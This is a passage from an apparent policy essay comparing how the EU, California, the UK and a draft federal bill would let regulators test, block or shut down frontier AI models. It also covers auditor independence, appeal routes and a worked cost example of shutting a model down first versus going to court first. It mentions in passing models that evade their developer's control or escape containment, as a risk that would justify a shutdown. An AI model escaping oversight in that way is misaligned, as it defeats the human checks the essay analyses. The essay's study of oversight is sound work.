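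1. **Alert.** A scientific panel of independent experts sends the AI Office a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office can also start without one.
2. **Information.** The Commission asks the developer for documents. It can fine a developer for a false or misleading answer.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it tests the model or appoints outside experts to do so.
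4. **Measures.** The Commission can require the developer to obey the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
5. **Hearing.** If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and lets it reply.
6. **Fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.
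7. **Court.** The developer can challenge the result before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The third step lets the Commission test a model without the developer's consent. The need for consent is the main weakness of the American and British testers. The Commission can demand the model's weights, source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. That keeps the test questions secret but leaves the Commission with the only record of the test, which the July rules don't require it to keep.

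The rules on outside experts are fairly strict. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, managers or staff. It also has to consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, which is unusual because most conflict-of-interest rules cover only financial ties to the company. A developer can object to an expert. But the Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so the people who issued a warning could then test whether it was justified. Goldman's argument about agreement between experts applies here, since a panel member's test adds less evidence than a test by someone outside the panel.

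A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. It can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. The full, unredacted file normally goes only to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company, who aren't allowed to share what they read. This is better than the British system of special advocates, because a technical expert can look for flaws in the test. But the expert can't ask the engineers who built the model whether a strange result has an innocent explanation.

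Even for those outsiders, the right to see the file does not cover internal documents and correspondence of the Commission or the scientific panel. These papers would be the most useful to a developer alleging that a finding was a pretext, as the emails in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon suggest.

In an emergency, the Commission can act much faster. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, it needs both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the developer has broken the Act. So if a developer had done everything the Act requires and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that the developer should have done more to reduce the risk.

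The safeguards are weakest for interim orders. A developer cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, and the July rules set no deadline for sending those findings and no expiry date for interim orders. The AI Act does adopt a right to be heard from EU product-safety law. Under this right, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. If the courts apply this right to interim orders, as they probably should, a developer would get a hearing but might have to argue its case without having seen the file.

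The court's powers also vary with the decision. *Article 101* of the Act allows the court to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, the developer would usually ask the court to annul the decision. On the science, the judges would then probably ask the questions from *Tetra Laval* about the quality of the evidence. They would not replace the Commission's risk estimate with their own. Suing doesn't suspend an order. To get it suspended, the developer has to persuade a judge separately that its case is arguable and that waiting would cause it serious harm.

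People who think the Commission has been too lenient have fewer options. Only companies that build products on a model have the right to file a complaint, and if their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear them before it closes the case. A hospital that fears attacks by a model it does not use could write to the Commission but could not insist on an answer.

In November, the Future of Life Institute commented on a companion set of draft rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports the draft's safeguards on access to the file, but asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information and for equal treatment of the parties over time limits. Better protection of outsiders would make sense for models too. Under the July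 rules, anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the Commission may show it to the developer, subject to redactions. That could deter an engineer who has evidence that a company misled its testers.

### California's auditors and its off switch

California is building its system around private auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify "independent verification organisations" to assess models for safety. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Neither law will lead to an audit soon. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September to speed up implementation, gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for certification.

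The same order asked for advice on going further, for instance by placing auditors inside developers' laboratories and having them verify that a "kill switch" works. A four-person expert group advised on the recommendations, which came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

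The state would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report republished by Lost Coast Outpost. This condition sensibly gives the developer a chance to fix the problem first. But the parties can disagree about whether the company refused, as the conflicting accounts of what Anthropic refused to do in June show. Under California's rule, a court might have to decide what counts as a refusal before considering any question about the model.

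The governor's summary does not specify who would review a shutdown order or by when. These are recommendations, so legislators would have to settle both points when they write a bill. If they did not, a developer could still ask a California court to set the order aside under the state's general law on official decisions, but the model would normally stay off until a judge intervened. A fixed hearing date would be a small burden on the state and would protect a developer from delay by an official with no reason to act quickly.

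Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, praised the report's detailed guidance on shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January and has promised to move quickly. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, as Gujarat does for polluting factories. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, because they want to be invited back.

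Having the state assign auditors would relieve that pressure but make them depend on the government. If officials shut down a model and the developer asked a licensed auditor to test whether it was dangerous, the auditor might have to contradict the government that controlled its licence and next assignment. A separate body could handle licences, or the law could forbid the state to revoke one because it disliked an auditor's finding. Neither would protect auditors completely, but the legal ban would give them grounds to challenge a revocation in court.

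The panel also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If researchers could use CalCompute to repeat evaluations, it would cover one of the main costs of a second-order check, though they would still need access to the model.

Enforcing the cap on AI that designs AI would require the hardest finding. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If a state set the legal limit at a doubling, a developer could dispute almost any finding that it had passed the limit. The panel's proposal that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate research is a more promising basis for enforcement, because an auditor can check that number against records.

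### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would make the government prove its case to a judge before it could stop a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe how it would work:

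1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most capable models. The developers can pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If the department wants to block the model, it asks a federal court for an order.
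4. The department has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

The 72-hour reporting period runs from the end of the assessment, so an evaluator that saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it. A better rule would start the period when the evaluator first has good evidence of the danger.

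According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. This standard, the opposite of the deference in *Baltimore Gas*, would give developers the fullest substantive review of any design here. It would also require a lay judge to choose between two sets of experts without being able to rely on either, which is the position that worried Bazelon.

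Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than he suggests, because the judge would reach this stage only after finding an imminent risk of a disaster. But a judge who then had to list only the reasons against acting on that risk would decide some close cases wrongly.

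The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The department would then have to meet its heavy burden of proof with evidence collected by a firm the developer had hired.

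Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Unlike the draft, that bill sets requirements for evaluators. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But the draft would override some state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

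Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He promised only to keep talking about blocking models.

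Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse, since a federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against it for its speech. But the draft might not have protected it in the other dispute of 2026, over the June order that used export controls against Fable 5. Stanciuc reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft, while Cimino says the draft leaves the government's export controls and national security powers in place. If Cimino is right, an official who could not prove an imminent risk in court could use export controls again and would have much less to prove.

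### Disagreements among the companies

On 15 October, the day before the leak, Anthropic sent Newsom a letter proposing a similar system for California. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that evaluators would take their concerns to the state's Attorney General, who could ask a court to pause a model. The court's order could also cover the company's own use of the model and further work on it.

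Anthropic was therefore asking California for a power that its federal draft, as Hashim reads it, would have taken from state courts. Under the letter's proposal, companies would also pay into a state-run fund for auditors, whereas the federal draft lets them pay evaluators directly. Cimino said the federal text did not include everything Anthropic wanted, so the differences may reflect the company's guess about what Congress would pass. Legislators in California or Congress could fairly ask Anthropic which version it prefers.

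The letter supports requiring every leading developer to be able to shut down its models quickly. It warns that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort, and it proposes smaller steps such as switching off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. Five days later, OpenAI wrote to Newsom backing shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but not court orders to block risky models. If only the company can shut down its models, nobody needs to appeal against an official finding, because no official can act on one. The people who would suffer from a mistake would have to trust the company to shut down its own models when necessary.

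In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the October draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This wait may be the most useful part of his proposal for checking a regulator's findings. An independent laboratory could repeat an evaluation in two months and report before anyone had acted on the first result. It would struggle to do so in the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409.

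David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. People who use that phrase usually worry that the leading companies will write rules that suit them and that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A power to block training would be an odd thing for the leaders to seek for that purpose, because it would affect them first. The charge is stronger against details such as who may evaluate a model and who pays, because a large company can shape these without anyone outside the field noticing. The October draft is some evidence for the charge, since its critics thought Anthropic had protected itself on those points.

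### A British regulator with power to compel

In Britain the worry is that officials have too little power over developers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group described the AI Security Institute as dependent on companies' cooperation and cut off from regulatory action.

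The case for compulsion is strong, but Parliament would also need to decide whether the new regulator should absorb the AI Security Institute. A merger would allow the same body to find a danger and act on it, but it would also remove the only British public body that could repeat the regulator's tests. If the two stayed separate, the institute could run the back-checks, provided it had not done the original test.

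Appeals could go to a specialist tribunal. Britain has one for competition cases, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where a lawyer sits with two other members who may be economists, accountants or business people. A similar panel for AI could include people who had run evaluations. Legislators would also have to decide how much of the regulator's decision the panel could review. The Competition Appeal Tribunal used to decide appeals against the communications regulator, Ofcom, on their merits, but in 2017 Parliament limited it to the narrower grounds used in judicial review. Merits appeals had let companies argue the whole case again, which took time. Such a delay would benefit a developer whose model was still on sale, while one whose model was off the market would want a quick decision.

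### Private regulators under licence

California's plan resembles an idea that one of its advisers had worked on for years. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Legislators would choose outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would develop their own methods for achieving them and apply for a licence. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government would monitor the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

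Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the specialist knowledge to write good technical rules for AI and that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. They say competing private firms could pay for that expertise and would profit from inventing better tests.

One objection is that the government still has to tell good private regulators from bad ones. A government that lacks the expertise to judge AI developers may also lack the expertise to judge their regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, while the banks selling those securities paid the agencies' fees.

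Hadfield and Clark reply that the government's remaining job is easier. It can measure whether each private regulator produces the required outcome without having to understand every method. It also has far fewer firms to watch than if it supervised the whole industry.

This works well for harms that happen often. A government can compare the crash rates of self-driving cars under each private regulator. It cannot do the same for engineered pandemics, because good and terrible regulators would both have no recorded disasters until the first one happened. For those risks, the government would have to test the regulators directly, for example by sending each of them the same model with a planted flaw. A market has an advantage over a single agency here. If four private regulators find the flaw and the fifth does not, the government learns something about the fifth, even if it could not have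 found the flaw itself.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market of private regulators and found that government rewards tend to fail when regulators receive them only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators are looking, so there is less to catch, and regulators no longer profit from investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding every private regulator except those that missed something they should have found, which again requires someone to discover what they missed.

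A market of private regulators would also give developers an unusually quick form of appeal, because a developer that disagreed with its regulator could hire another. Some would leave because the regulator had made a mistake, but many would leave because it was strict. The government could discourage this by keeping each finding attached to the model when its developer changed regulators. The new regulator would have to publish its reasons for disagreeing with the old one, and officials could run their own test where the two disagreed.

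Anthropic's October draft keeps Hadfield and Clark's private evaluators but drops the licences. Hadfield and Clark intend the licences to prevent the race to the bottom that Bullock predicts.

### Court first or shutdown first

The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who makes the finding? | Who can test it? | Who rules on a challenge? | Can people use the model meanwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
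| EU rules | The Commission | The developer's outside experts, from the file | The EU courts | Not after an interim order, unless a judge suspends it |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Licensed auditors | Legislators have yet to decide | Not after an emergency order |
| Anthropic's federal draft | The Commerce Department | Experts for either side | A federal judge, without deference | Yes, until the judge rules |
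| Anthropic's letter to Newsom | Evaluators, then the Attorney General | Experts for either side | A state court | Yes, until the judge rules |
| Regulatory market | A licensed private regulator | A rival private regulator | The licensing authority | Depends on the private regulator's rules |

Most of the disagreement is about the last column. Mowshowitz thinks officials should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. He adds that this already happened with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. Anthropic wants the argument to happen before a model is taken down.

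An invented emergency shows what each side is risking. An auditor reports that a popular model can be made to attack hospital networks. If the report is right, attacks will cause $200 million of damage a day while the model stays available. Switching the model off costs its users and its developer $20 million a day. A judge needs ten days to hear the case and then gets the answer right. Over those ten days, the losses are:

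| | The report is right | The report is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court first | $2 billion in attacks | Nothing |
| Shutdown first | $200 million in lost use | $200 million in lost use |

Shutting down first costs $200 million whether or not the report is right. Going to court first has an expected cost of $2 billion multiplied by the chance that the report is right, so the two options are equal when that chance is 10%. If officials think the chance is 30%, going to court first has an expected cost of $600 million, and they should shut the model down. If they think it is 5%, the expected cost is $100 million, and they should wait for the judge.

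Under the thresholds in Anthropic's draft, the department could probably win this case, since the damage would pass $1 billion on the fifth day, halfway through the hearing.

These sums depend on a prompt review after a shutdown, which the developer wants but officials may not. If the hearing took 100 days instead of ten, a wrong shutdown would cost $2 billion. Officials would then need to be about 53% sure to justify shutting the model down without waiting for a ten-day hearing. A deadline for review protects the public as well as the developer, because it lets officials act on weaker evidence without doing much harm if they are wrong.

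Smaller interventions have a similar effect. If officials could stop the attacks by disabling only the model's hacking abilities, at a cost of $2 million a day, acting at once would be worthwhile if the chance of danger were 1%. Anthropic's letter makes a good point here, although someone would have to test whether the smaller step worked.

Mowshowitz's point about permanent harm is a reason to act on a smaller chance of disaster. If the possible loss is $1 trillion instead of $2 billion, officials should shut the model down even when the chance of that loss is only 0.02%. A worried official, or one who wanted an excuse, might decide that almost any capable model meets that threshold. An emergency order should therefore require some evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a test log or a working jailbreak, as well as a large possible loss.

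American workplace-safety law offers a compromise that Cimino and Mowshowitz each cite in support of their own side. When workers are in imminent danger, the Labor Secretary asks a federal court for an order, as Cimino wants. But the judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, as Mowshowitz points out. Such an order lasts at most five days. In the example, a wrong five-day shutdown would cost $100 million, unless the judge extended it. A judge can decide in an afternoon whether there is enough evidence to justify a five-day shutdown, a much easier question than whether the model is dangerous.

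None of these procedures can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If a developer is about to publish the weights, going to court first is safe only if the release waits for the ruling.

The developer bears much of the loss from a mistaken shutdown, while hospitals and their patients would bear the harm from mistakenly delaying one. In US federal courts, a private party that wins a temporary order normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt. Legislators could make the government compensate a developer for a shutdown that a court later found unjustified. That would discourage officials from ordering shutdowns on a pretext, though it might also make an official with a small budget hesitate in a real emergency.
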